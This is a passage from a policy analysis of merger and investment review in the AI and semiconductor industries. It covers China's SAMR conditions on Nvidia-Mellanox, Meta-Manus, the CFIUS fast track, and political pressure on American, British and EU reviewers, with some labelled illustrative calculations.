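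Call-in powers are more flexible but less predictable. In an invented example, a dominant company offers $500 million for a start-up that would be worth $250 million without the deal. A review costs $5 million and has a one in five chance of ending the deal. The expected loss from a review is 5 + 0.2 × 250 = $55 million, or 11 per cent of the price. If the authority calls in only one such deal in twenty, the expected loss per deal is $2.75 million, about half a per cent of the price. That would probably deter few investors, as long as they trusted the authority to use the power rarely.

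The most direct change would be to treat licence-and-hire deals as mergers. The FTC set a precedent in 2013 when it extended its filing rules to more exclusive licences for drug patents, and a federal appeals court upheld the change. A rule for AI could require a filing when a company pays more than a set amount for a start-up's technology and hires a large part of its technical staff within a year. It would probably cover Groq. Whether it covered Poolside would depend on where the FTC set the staff threshold, and some companies would surely hire just below it.

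Reviewers would find these cases difficult, according to the competition policy publication ProMarket, because hiring a start-up's engineers can improve the buyer's products or remove a future competitor, and nobody can be sure beforehand which start-ups would have succeeded. Nvidia's spokesperson said that the law should protect the rights of inventors and employees to pursue their ambitions. A filing rule would not stop individual engineers from changing jobs, but it could delay a whole team's move for months.

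Investors would lose some quick and profitable sales if these deals were reviewed. Poolside plans to pass the entire $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027. But leaving these deals unreviewed can hurt start-ups. In 2025, Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49 per cent of the data-labelling company Scale AI and hired its chief executive. Google and other customers then left, and Scale cut 200 jobs.

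A filing rule limited to very large payments by dominant companies seems to justify the burden it imposes. Few start-ups receive such an offer, and only a review before the staff move is likely to preserve a competitor. The case for treating every minority stake or cloud contract as a merger is much weaker, because many young AI companies need both to get any compute. Vaithyanathan also accepts that a test broad enough to catch scattered influence would catch ordinary investment.

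Some proposals would ban chip designers from investing in AI developers, or ban cloud providers from competing with the developers they supply, instead of reviewing each deal. These bans would cover stakes that merger reviewers now let through, but would also cut off some of the largest sources of money for new AI companies.

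## How China uses merger and investment review

Chinese regulators can rule on a merger between two foreign companies if both sell enough in China. In March 2019, Nvidia agreed to buy the networking company Mellanox. Neither company was Chinese, but Mellanox had $372 million of sales in China that year, more than a quarter of its revenue, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia’s China Deal Kept From U.S. Investors Raises National Security Questions* (2026). At the time, a filing was mandatory only if two parties each had 400 million yuan of sales in China, and Mellanox had more than six times that amount.

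Since 2022, SAMR has been able to fine companies up to 10 per cent of the previous year's turnover for closing a deal without approval, and to make them reverse it, if the deal harms competition or might do so. If the deal poses no such risk, the usual maximum fine is 5 million yuan, about $700,000.

Losing the Chinese market would usually cost a company far more. When Qualcomm was trying to buy the Dutch chipmaker NXP, about $14.6 billion of its annual revenue, roughly 65 per cent, came from China, though much of that was from phones built there for export. NXP's worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion. Qualcomm would have risked more revenue than it stood to gain by closing the deal against Beijing's wishes.

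SAMR can also end a deal without prohibiting it, by taking so long that the merger contract expires. The companies then have no decision to appeal. A full review can take 180 days, and companies that run out of time often withdraw and file again. China Briefing's *China Merger Control Conditions* (2026) reports that SAMR now routinely pauses the review period and takes much longer than the statutory limits.

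### Nvidia and Mellanox

The European Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox without conditions on 19 December 2019, which left China's as the last major approval the deal needed. Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020) gives the timetable. The companies had notified SAMR, China's merger regulator, in April 2019, but it did not formally accept the filing until August. They withdrew the filing in February 2020, just before the deadline, and SAMR accepted a new one three days later. SAMR approved the deal on 16 April, 362 days after the first notification.

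Nvidia and Mellanox did not compete, so SAMR's concern was about conglomerate effects. It thought the merged company could use its position in GPUs to make customers buy its networking products too. SAMR put Nvidia's share of GPU accelerators at 90 to 95 per cent worldwide and 95 to 100 per cent in China. Mellanox had 80 to 85 per cent of the Chinese market for specialised network equipment such as InfiniBand, and 65 to 70 per cent for high-speed Ethernet adapters.

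Suppose a data centre spends $100 on GPUs for every $15 on networking (these figures are invented). If Nvidia offered 10 per cent off the GPUs to customers who also bought its network equipment, a rival that sells only network equipment would have to cut its price from $15 to $5 to match the offer, even if its product were just as good.

The approval came with seven conditions. SAMR published five of them, which EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* summarises:

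1. Nvidia and Mellanox could not force customers to buy their products together or impose unreasonable terms.
2. They had to keep supplying China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
3. Nvidia's GPUs had to work with other companies' network equipment, and Mellanox's equipment with other companies' accelerators.
4. Mellanox had to keep its open-source commitments for the software that passes data between machines.
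5. The merged company had to protect confidential information it received from rival manufacturers.

The second condition also required that customers and distributors be able to stockpile up to a year's supply of the two companies' products. Akin Gump had not seen SAMR require this before, and thought it partly reflected fears that Washington would tighten export controls. Those fears were reasonable, since the American government had restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019, during the review.

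SAMR kept the other two conditions confidential. According to Akin Gump, neither SAMR nor its predecessor had done this in any earlier decision. The conditions last until SAMR removes them, and Nvidia had to wait six years before applying for their removal.

### A duty to supply and a ban on supplying

American export controls made the supply condition very hard to keep. In October 2022, the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, including the H800, but the United States restricted those too a year later. Nvidia could therefore break the condition even while still selling to China, because American law made it offer Chinese customers worse chips than it offered other customers. Nvidia acknowledged its obligations under both the condition and the export controls in its filings, according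 to China Money Network.

SAMR began investigating Nvidia on 9 December 2024, a week after the United States tightened controls on advanced memory and chipmaking tools. CTech reported that the investigation concerned possible violations of the anti-monopoly law and of Nvidia's commitments on Mellanox.

On 15 September 2025, SAMR announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated both. Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) reported that American and Chinese officials were about to begin a second day of trade talks in Madrid. In its short statement, SAMR did not identify which conditions Nvidia had broken. Nvidia later told investors that the findings concerned its compliance with American export controls, according to Reuters's *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026).

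Two days after the finding, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for them, so protecting Chinese customers can't have been Beijing's only aim. Washington was bargaining over the same products. Fortune (2025) described the US administration as torn between keeping Nvidia's technology from China and keeping Chinese companies dependent on it.

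After President Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea that October, the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies, including antitrust ones. As of early December 2026, SAMR had announced no final findings on Nvidia.

### The promise about Israeli technology

Congress learned more about what Nvidia had promised when the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, answered questions under oath in a closed interview with two House committees on 2 December 2026. The first account came that evening from John Moolenaar, a committee chairman, who issued a statement accusing Nvidia of making a "secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party not to onshore critical technology" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

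The chairmen released the transcript of Teter's interview five days later in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast, says Teter described "non public" conditions. After Chinese regulators threatened to block the deal, Nvidia agreed not to move key Mellanox technology from Israel to the United States. Teter said the regulators did not want Nvidia to "turn Mellanox technology into U.S. technology" that Chinese customers could no longer get.

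At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Jensen Huang also objected to the word "secret" and called the agreement non-public. He explained that Nvidia had wanted to keep Mellanox's engineers in Israel and expand there anyway, according to Kim (2026), *Nvidia's Huang Acknowledges Nonpublic Agreement With China Over Mellanox Deal*. Huang said Mellanox had 2,500 people there when Nvidia bought it and that Nvidia now has about 7,000, according to Shalev (2026), *Huang Promised Beijing To Keep Israeli Tech Out of America*. If Huang is right, Nvidia promised little beyond what it already planned, but the promise still gave Beijing a say over any later change of plan.

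American export rules cover anything shipped from the United States, but they cover a foreign-made product only in certain cases, such as when it contains enough controlled American parts or relies on certain American technology. Keeping Mellanox's work in Israel therefore made it harder for the United States to block sales to Chinese buyers, though it has since extended its rules to many more foreign-made chips. Some of the outside parties in the British review of Nvidia and Arm had a similar worry about American export rules.

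Nobody has published the wording of the promise, so it could concern factories, designs, patents or staff. Trade experts cited by China Money Network took it to mean production, while Huang talked about engineers. On 3 December, Reuters could not establish whether the promise was one of SAMR's two confidential conditions. The Associated Press account makes it more likely that it was, because it says the concession was blacked out in documents about the deal. If so, the other condition is still secret. Moolenaar did not say whether the promise remains in force. Nvidia became eligible in April 2026 to apply for the removal of SAMR's conditions, but they bind the company until SAMR agrees to remove them.

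CBS News' *Inside Nvidia's "secret agreement" with Beijing* (2026) makes a stronger accusation, that the 2020 agreement helped state-controlled Chinese companies get around American export controls. Some of the evidence appears in China Money Network, which reports that in May 2024 Greattown, a company majority-owned by a Chinese state fund, disclosed a cluster of about 1,000 H800 chips linked by Mellanox equipment. Fast networking helps a buyer get more out of weaker chips. But the filings don't show whether Greattown got its H800s before or after the ban, and Mellanox had been selling in China long before Nvidia bought it. Nvidia says it has always complied with export rules.

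### Other chip deals

SAMR's decisions on other large chip deals have often come close to American measures against Chinese technology companies.

| Deal | Western reviews | What happened in China | American measures around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm–NXP | Cleared, with EU conditions in January 2018 | No approval; abandoned in July 2018 | Ban on sales to the Chinese company ZTE in April 2018, lifted in July; first large tariffs in July |
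| Nvidia–Mellanox | Cleared by December 2019 | Conditions in April 2020 | Restrictions on Huawei from May 2019 |
| AMD–Xilinx | Cleared by mid-2021 | Conditions in January 2022 | No major new chip controls |
| Intel–Tower | No public objection | No approval; abandoned in August 2023 | Chip export controls in October 2022; outbound investment order in August 2023 |
| Synopsys–Ansys | Conditions in 2025 | Conditions in July 2025 | Halt on sales of chip design software to China, May to July 2025 |
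| Qualcomm–Autotalks | Abandoned in 2024, completed in June 2025 | Investigation in October 2025 | Export rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025 |

Qualcomm's attempted purchase of NXP is the clearest case of political bargaining. Eight other authorities had approved the deal, but SAMR had not, when Qualcomm gave up in July 2018 and paid NXP a $2 billion termination fee. SAMR said that Qualcomm's proposed remedies had not resolved its competition concerns and that the agency had been willing to keep talking. In December, after Trump and Xi had dinner in Buenos Aires, the White House said Xi was open to approving the deal if Qualcomm proposed it again. Qualcomm replied that the deal was over. If the White House described Xi's offer accurately, competition was no longer the deciding issue, because nothing about the chip market had changed since July.

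Intel's failed purchase of Tower is harder to explain on competition grounds than any other deal in the table. Tower is an Israeli foundry that makes analogue and other specialised chips, and it had little more than 1 per cent of world foundry revenue. Intel was only beginning to make chips for other companies. It agreed to pay $5.4 billion in February 2022, waited 18 months for Chinese approval, and then paid Tower $353 million to end the deal. SAMR gave no public reason for not approving the deal. By the end of 2025, demand for Tower's optical chips for AI data centres had helped push its shares to more than twice what Intel had offered.

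China's review of AMD's purchase of Xilinx looks much more like an ordinary one. SAMR worried that AMD would tie its processors to Xilinx's programmable chips, and it imposed six-year conditions much like the public ones on the Mellanox deal, which also ran for six years. One required Xilinx's chips to keep working with Arm-based processors. Approval came 15 months after the deal was announced, but China allowed one of the largest American chip mergers ever.

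SAMR was reviewing the merger of Synopsys and Ansys when the US government told Synopsys, in late May 2025, to stop selling design software in China. The Financial Times reported in June that SAMR had postponed its decision. The US government lifted the restriction on 2 July, and SAMR approved the merger on 14 July. Like the Western authorities, SAMR relied on the companies' plan to sell two overlapping software businesses. It also required them to honour Chinese customers' contracts and keep supplying China on fair terms. American, British and EU officials had all found the same competition problem, so it was real, but the delay was probably political.

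Qualcomm's purchase of Autotalks did not automatically require a Chinese filing because Autotalks was too small. SAMR told Qualcomm in March 2024 that it had to file anyway, and Qualcomm replied two days later that it was dropping the deal. Qualcomm then completed the purchase in June 2025 without filing, which gave SAMR good legal grounds for a case. SAMR could have announced the case at any time after that, but did so on 10 October, a day after China expanded its rare earth export controls and three weeks before Trump and Xi met.

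Two further cases from 2023 give conflicting evidence on whether US-China relations affect SAMR's decisions. In July, SAMR approved the American chip company MaxLinear's purchase of Silicon Motion, a Taiwanese maker of memory controllers, despite the export controls the United States had imposed the previous autumn. MaxLinear then abandoned the deal for its own reasons. In November, SAMR approved Broadcom's purchase of VMware six days after President Biden met Xi in California. Broadcom had been waiting for months, so the meeting may well have helped.

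### Meta and Manus

China used investment screening rather than merger control against Meta's purchase of Manus. Manus makes an AI agent, software that can carry out tasks such as writing an app or preparing a budget. Meta announced the deal in December 2025, at a valuation of more than $2 billion. By then, Manus's Chinese founders had moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut its staff in China. Meta said Manus would have no Chinese owners and would stop operating in China.

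On 27 April 2026, the NDRC's screening office prohibited Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. The one-line announcement gave no reasons (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*). Manus's website already described the company as part of Meta, so the order probably meant undoing a completed deal. Meta said that the transaction had complied fully with the law and that it expected "an appropriate resolution". Trump was due to visit Beijing the next month.

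Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, thinks in *The Meta-Manus deal* that China's block on Meta's acquisition of Manus was the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign AI acquisition under its 2021 screening rules. Those rules cover both direct and indirect investment in China, and define control to include material influence over a company's technology or staff. Zhou infers that officials applied them despite Manus's Singapore address because the company had developed much of its technology in China and still had Chinese founders, engineers and data. Officials probably also saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid Chinese rules.

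Broadcom had escaped CFIUS by moving its legal home, but the same approach did not work for Manus. The US Treasury, whose outbound investment rules took effect in January 2025, has proposed changes under which it would also consider more than where a company is headquartered. Both governments could therefore treat a start-up with Chinese roots as Chinese, the US when it raises American money and China when it tries to sell itself.

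Beijing's practical power over Meta resembles its power over chipmakers. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but about $18 billion of Meta's 2024 revenue, or about 11 per cent, came from companies based in China, most of which were advertising to customers abroad. Meta therefore has a strong reason to take even a one-line order seriously. Even if an order makes Meta return shares and code, its engineers will still know what they have already learned from Manus.

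The case did not concern compute directly, because Manus is not a chip company and its agent relied partly on other companies' models. But Zhou expects Chinese officials to apply the same reasoning to semiconductors and computing infrastructure. A Chinese chip designer would now be taking a large risk by trying to move abroad and sell itself to an American buyer.

### Mergers among Chinese chip companies

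The Chinese government encourages domestic chip companies to combine. *China chip toolmakers move to consolidate in self-reliance drive* (Liu, 2026) describes state-backed makers of chipmaking equipment buying smaller rivals to create national champions. In June 2026, Piotech, which makes machines that deposit thin films on wafers, said it planned to take control of Wuxi Shangji, a younger company with related products. The state semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, is Piotech's largest shareholder, with 16.5 per cent, and also owns shares in some of Piotech's competitors.

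SAMR has published conditions for many semiconductor deals, and every one involved a company from outside mainland China. This pattern does not prove favouritism. Chinese chip companies are mostly much smaller than Nvidia or AMD, so many of their deals fall below the filing thresholds. A merger between two companies with the same controlling owner doesn't need a filing. A merger of two small toolmakers might also increase competition with the large foreign suppliers.

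A better comparison would be a merger that gave a large Chinese chip designer control over something its domestic rivals needed, and one nearly happened. In May 2025, Hygon, which designs processors and AI accelerators, announced a merger with Sugon, which builds servers and supercomputers. Other Chinese server makers use Hygon's chips, so SAMR could have worried about foreclosure, as it did with Nvidia. The companies called off the merger that December, citing changed market conditions, so SAMR never had to decide whether to treat them as strictly as Nvidia.

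SAMR sometimes acts against domestic companies in other industries. In 2021, it blocked Tencent's plan to merge China's two largest video game streaming sites, Huya and DouYu. In 2022 and 2023, it imposed conditions on purely Chinese deals in air cargo, chemicals and medicines. These industries matter less to technological self-reliance than chips do.

### Competition or rivalry between states

Critics of SAMR suspect geopolitical capture, meaning that rivalry or bargaining between states decides a review instead of the legal test. The US Chamber of Commerce made an early version of this complaint in *Competing Interests in China's Competition Law Enforcement* (2014), which stressed that Chinese officials had aimed their merger interventions at deals involving foreign companies. The Chamber is a business lobby with an interest in the matter, but the pattern it described was real.

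However, foreign companies may propose more of the large deals that raise competition problems. Researchers would have to compare similar foreign and domestic deals to separate the two explanations. This is difficult because SAMR explains its reasoning only when it blocks a deal or imposes conditions. From 2020 to 2023, it completed more than 2,500 reviews and approved 17 deals with conditions. For the deals it cleared unconditionally, it published little more than the companies' names.

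The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang offers a different explanation in *Bureaucratic Politics and China's Anti-Monopoly Law* (2014). Merger officials consult other ministries and industry groups, which speak for the Chinese companies that buy from the merging parties. This bargaining can produce merger conditions that favour those buyers even if no leader has ordered officials to obstruct foreigners. In *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism* (2021), Zhang adds that companies rarely challenge the authorities in court, so officials face few outside checks on what they demand. Her evidence comes mainly from how the agencies work and from individual cases, so it is more useful for explaining how bias could arise than for measuring its extent.

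The timing of decisions is suggestive, but it is easy to read too much into it. Suppose that American measures affecting Chinese technology arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance that at least one falls in the t years before a given Chinese decision is:

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

If the United States announces six measures a year, a Chinese decision made at a random time has a 39 per cent chance of falling within 30 days of one, and an 11 per cent chance of falling within a week. A single decision within a month of an American measure is therefore weak evidence that the two are connected. The series of cases in the table is stronger evidence, but critics tend to remember the decisions that fit the pattern.

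SAMR's defenders can reply that its conditions mostly address ordinary competition concerns, namely bundling, refusal to supply, poor compatibility and misuse of rivals' secrets. The CMA feared the same harms from a merger of Nvidia and Arm. Nvidia's later growth in networking also supports SAMR's worry about Mellanox. In a single quarter in autumn 2025, Nvidia's networking business took in about $8 billion, more than the $6.9 billion Nvidia had paid for Mellanox. China also imposes supply conditions outside the chip industry. China Briefing found similar ones in 2025 approvals that affected imports such as soybeans, lithium and copper.

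This reply works for most of the published conditions on Mellanox, but not for the stockpiling rule or the promise about Israel. A company could shut out its rivals as easily from Israel as from California. Those two terms protected Chinese customers from the American government, not from Nvidia. They might still be lawful in China, where SAMR can consider national economic development. That broader mandate makes capture harder to define there than in the United States or the EU.

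The best evidence of capture is that Chinese leaders have apparently been willing to bargain over the outcomes of reviews and investigations. Xi's reported offer on NXP in 2018 and the promise to drop chip investigations in 2025 both followed meetings with Trump. Only the White House has described either as a concession to Washington. A company planning a chip merger would be wise to expect conditions on supply and compatibility in any case, and to set a contract deadline late enough to outlast a trade dispute.

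## Political pressure on American, British and European reviewers

Politicians have a legitimate part in deal review. They appoint the people who run it, and in investment screening they often make the decision themselves. Capture begins when something other than the legal test decides a case. That could be bargaining with another state, as critics suspect in China, or a favour to a company or a group of voters at home. Four signs help to tell capture from ordinary security policy:

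- conditions that have nothing to do with the stated risk
- decisions timed to fit trade talks
- different decisions in similar cases
- lobbyists who get around the officials handling the case

None of these is proof, and some are much better evidence than others. What matters is how much more often a sign appears in captured reviews than in honest ones:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the sign if captured ÷ chance if honest)

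Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that politics decided a case. If conditions unrelated to the case appear in 40 per cent of politically decided reviews and 4 per cent of others, finding one raises that chance to 71 per cent. If 60 per cent of politically decided reviews and 40 per cent of others end near a round of trade talks, such timing raises the chance from 20 per cent to only 27 per cent. These figures are invented, but governments hold trade talks so often that timing alone will rarely be strong evidence of political influence.

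### Gulf funds and the Known Investor programme

Gulf state funds have become some of the largest foreign investors in American AI. MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi fund chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), has invested in OpenAI and xAI. In October 2025, MGX, BlackRock, Nvidia, Microsoft and others agreed to buy the American company Aligned Data Centers for $40 billion.

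The Treasury is building a fast track that could help such funds. Trump's America First Investment Policy called for one based on "objective standards" (Gibson Dunn, 2026). Under the resulting Known Investor programme, investors give CFIUS detailed information about themselves before they have a deal to file. CFIUS tested the idea on a sample of frequent filers, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Membership would not guarantee approval or remove any duty to file. The Treasury expects to start the programme in 2027, according to Fitzgerald's *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026).

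The government justifies the programme on grounds of efficiency, saying officials shouldn't have to ask a familiar investor the same questions every time. CFIUS already cleared 67 per cent of its 2025 cases within the first 30 or 45 days, excluding days lost to government shutdowns, so the programme would help most with the remaining third.

The proposed criteria concern an investor's history with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties or "Adversary Countries", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). They do not formally limit membership to particular countries. The law firm Pillsbury expects frequent filers from countries that CFIUS considers low-risk to benefit most. If the questionnaire cost $500,000 to complete and saved $100,000 of delay per deal, an investor would need more than five deals to gain anything. A large state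 fund would then get a faster review than a small Japanese company making its first American purchase, even if the Japanese company posed less risk.

The Treasury announced its fast-track pilot in May 2025, days before Trump toured the Gulf to collect investment pledges. But Trump had ordered the fast track in February, so the timing is weak evidence of a bargain. CFIUS also reports that in 2025 its officials secured investment security commitments in trade agreements for the first time. Persuading allies to screen Chinese investors is ordinary security policy, although it puts screening on the agenda of trade talks.

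Similar cases are hard to compare for signs of political pressure. CFIUS reportedly forced a Saudi Aramco fund to sell its stake in the chip start-up Rain in 2023, and Gulf funds have since bought into much more important AI companies. The difference could reflect fewer rights attached to the newer stakes, better guarantees about China, or a friendlier White House. Business ties add to the suspicion of political influence. In 2025, Abu Dhabi's MGX invested $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance using a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company part-owned by Trump's family. The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and nobody has published evidence that the investment influenced CFIUS.

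Outsiders would struggle to find such evidence. *A Tale of Two Statutes*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, quotes a similar complaint about a Russian state company's purchase of the uranium producer Uranium One. Because CFIUS works in secret, commentators could not tell whether it had weighed better relations with Russia against the security risk.

Political pressure can also work against Gulf investors. In 2006, CFIUS decided without a full investigation to let the UAE's Dubai Ports World buy a British company that managed six major American ports. The reaction in Congress led Dubai Ports World to give up the American operations, and Congress tightened the law the following year (Takiguchi, 2026, *Economic Security as National Security*).

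### The golden share in US Steel

Japan's Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy US Steel for about $14 billion. The steelworkers' union, Biden and Trump all opposed the sale, in an election year when US Steel's home state, Pennsylvania, was closely contested. The members of CFIUS could not agree on whether conditions would be enough. Biden blocked the deal on 3 January 2025, citing a risk to domestic steel supply. Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the deal on 13 June.

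In return, Nippon promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028 and gave the government a golden share, which carries special rights no matter how much of the company others own. While Trump is president, he can appoint a director, and U.S. Steel needs his consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, move jobs abroad or close certain plants. After he leaves office, these rights pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

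The government justifies these rights as a way to keep steel production in the United States. That explains the conditions on production and plants, since the stated risk was that Nippon might cut American capacity, but not the requirement that the company get permission to change its name.

Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, and Trump approved it less than six months later. Nippon had raised its promised investment from $2.7 billion, which explains part of the change, but Trump was also negotiating tariffs with Japan when he decided. Politics clearly influenced the case, though Biden's decision may have been the more political one, since he refused a buyer from a close ally.

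In September 2025, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel slabs at a plant in Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that the commerce secretary had told the company's chief executive that Trump would use his veto under the golden share. A similar share in a chipmaker would let a president intervene, for years after a review, in its decisions about where to put factories.

### The government's stake in Intel

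In August 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in China, but praised him after they met. Two weeks after the demand, the US government agreed to buy about 10 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly with chip subsidies it had already awarded but not paid.

The administration argued that taxpayers should get something for their subsidies and the country needs an American company able to make advanced chips. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It received the right to buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its factory business falls below 51 per cent, which discourages Intel from selling the factories.

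The government's purchase of Intel shares did not need a reviewer's approval, but it gave the government a financial interest in later reviews. Intel's shares rose from about $24.90 to $30.57 on the September day Nvidia announced its $5 billion investment. The government's deal covered 433 million shares, so their value rose by about $2.5 billion.

There is no evidence that the US government's stake in Intel influenced the FTC when it cleared Nvidia's investment in the company, and a purchase of 4 per cent would probably have passed anyway. The conflict of interest would matter much more if Nvidia tried to buy Intel outright, or if a competitor complained that the two companies were favouring each other.

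### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

The purchase of Juniper Networks by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) left an unusually full public record of lobbying. Juniper makes networking equipment for offices and data centres, including some for AI. HPE agreed to buy it for $14 billion in January 2024, and the Justice Department sued to block the deal a year later. The lawsuit was about wireless networks for large organisations, a market where Cisco was first, HPE second and Juniper third.

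The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, based on documents and testimony that a group of states obtained. HPE hired three people with connections in the new administration. It offered to license some of Juniper's network-management software and proposed an "Invest in America" plan with commitments on American jobs, visas and university grants. The department's antitrust staff rejected the offer and wanted HPE to sell Juniper's whole business serving offices and branches, including its wireless products.

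HPE then appealed to senior officials outside the antitrust division. Its chief legal officer and one of its lobbyists had also met the deputy director of the CIA and a senior defence official. In June 2025, less than two weeks before the trial, the department's leaders settled. HPE had to license the software and sell Instant On, a business aimed mostly at smaller customers.

Instant On had about 0.1 per cent of the market. The government's own expert calculated that the merger raised the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by 343 points to 3,874. Cutting the merged company's share from 26.7 to 26.6 per cent would undo only about five of those points. The software licence could matter more, because the software had helped Juniper grow from 1.7 to 10.7 per cent of the North American market in five years.

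The department dismissed two senior antitrust officials soon afterwards for what it called insubordination. One of them, Roger Alford, testified that Gail Slater, the head of the antitrust division, had told him a lobbyist threatened to destroy her job unless she approved a settlement. Slater left in February 2026.

The government defended the settlement as a reasonable way to avoid the risk of losing at trial. HPE also argued that a larger American networking company would help national security, and intelligence officials, including the CIA's director, supported it. Slater disagreed that creating national champions would help national security.

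There are serious arguments for the settlement. The department's staff may have advised against suing, and the merged company's share was below the 30 per cent at which the Supreme Court presumed a merger unlawful in 1963. Freshfields describes the licence favourably, as a remedy that equips rivals to compete and needs little monitoring. The jobs plan had nothing to do with wireless competition, but the department left it out of the final terms, and HPE denies any side deal. However, the lobbyists' access is the strongest sign of capture, because senior officials accepted terms much weaker than their staff had sought.

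Judge Casey Pitts reviewed the settlement under the Tunney Act of 1974. Congress passed that law after the Nixon administration settled a merger case with the conglomerate ITT, which had supposedly offered to help pay for the Republican convention. Under the act, a judge can approve a Justice Department antitrust settlement only after finding that it is in the public interest.

Pitts found that HPE had failed to disclose its contacts with national security officials, and that the department had failed to disclose other remedies it had considered. He still approved the settlement in August 2026. The states had uncovered the missing facts, and he could not reject the terms solely because of how the parties had reached them. He also could not force the department to go to trial. If he rejected the settlement, the department might drop the case, and the merger would go ahead without conditions.

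*HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that legal experts have asked whether the Act still has any practical effect. The Act did produce the evidence that outsiders can use to judge the case. The states can also sue over the merger themselves, though it gets harder to undo as the companies combine.

### Britain's instruction to favour growth

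In January 2025, British ministers replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, who had once run Amazon's British business. In May, the government issued a "strategic steer" asking the CMA to prioritise growth and investment, and to consider whether action by foreign authorities would be enough in global deals. Ministers argued that slow and unpredictable regulation was discouraging investment. The steer is not binding, and the legal test for mergers did not change.

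The CMA aimed to cut the preparatory stage before a formal review from 65 working days to 40, and to clear simple cases in 25 working days instead of 35. It also became more willing to accept promises from companies about their future conduct. These changes could benefit companies without weakening the legal test for mergers.

The CMA's AI decisions show no clear change under the new chair. It let four of the five AI partnerships through in 2024, before Gurr replaced Bokkerink, so Gurr's background cannot explain the decision on Amazon and Anthropic. The fifth decision, on Microsoft and OpenAI, came six weeks after the change and had the same result. On the same day, the CMA accepted the companies' remedies in the Synopsys–Ansys merger, but it had provisionally agreed to them before Bokkerink left.

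Full investigations are too rare for a quick statistical test. Suppose the CMA used to open an average of four a year and then opened only two. If they arise independently at a steady rate, the chance of two or fewer in a year is:

P = e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4 + 4²/2) ≈ 24 per cent

Even a fall by half could easily be due to chance. Companies may also propose bolder deals when they expect leniency, which would hide a real change in the CMA's standards.

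In January 2026, the government proposed replacing the independent panels that decide second-phase cases with committees of the CMA's board, a change that could matter more than the steer. The government said this would make decisions quicker and more accountable. It would also give board members, whom ministers appoint and can remove, more influence over those decisions.

### American threats and European champions

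The European Commission faces pressure from Washington as well as from its own member states. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for favouring its own advertising technology, and Trump threatened new tariffs the same day. News reports said the EU's trade commissioner had delayed the fine by a few days because the EU was waiting for lower American tariffs on cars. In December, Trump's trade office named European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, that could face restrictions if the EU kept up what the office called discrimination against American firms.

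The American government justifies its pressure by arguing that EU rules and fines fall mainly on American companies. They do, but American companies also hold most of the dominant positions in the affected markets. Freshfields notes that the administration may respond with trade measures when it thinks antitrust enforcement targets American firms disproportionately.

The delay to the European Commission's fine on Google is only a small sign of capture, because the Commission still imposed the fine and the case concerned abuse of dominance rather than a merger. No published evidence shows that a tariff threat has changed the outcome of an EU review of an AI or chip merger, though such an effect would be hard to detect if officials chose not to open an investigation.

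Pressure from inside Europe is older. After the Commission blocked a merger between the train makers Siemens and Alstom in 2019, the French and German governments called for rules that would let European companies grow large enough to compete with China's. Supporters of the Commission's draft merger guidelines say that European companies need scale to pay for research and infrastructure. Critics reply that a company protected at home has less reason to improve.

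The Commission can credit a merger with greater scale or resilience without being captured, as long as it applies the same standard to everyone. For example, a European and an American company with equal market shares might each bid for the same cloud provider. If the Commission accepted promises of resilience only from the European bidder, it would be favouring that company for its nationality unless it could show why European ownership made supplies more secure.

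### What the courts can check

Because American agencies need a court order to block a merger, companies can contest a politically motivated lawsuit on its merits at trial. American courts can do little when politicians are too lenient, since a judge cannot order the Justice Department to sue, but in Britain and the EU, competitors can sometimes challenge an approval in court.

Courts scrutinize security decisions far less. According to Takiguchi, the statute behind CFIUS expressly bars courts from reviewing the president's actions and findings, and Supreme Court precedents would protect most of those decisions from challenges on the merits even without that bar. Courts can still review whether the buyer received a fair process.

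That distinction comes from the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014). Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four companies developing wind farms near a naval site in Oregon without first seeking approval. CFIUS restricted its access to the land, and in 2012 President Obama ordered it to sell. Ralls sued, saying nobody had shown it the evidence.

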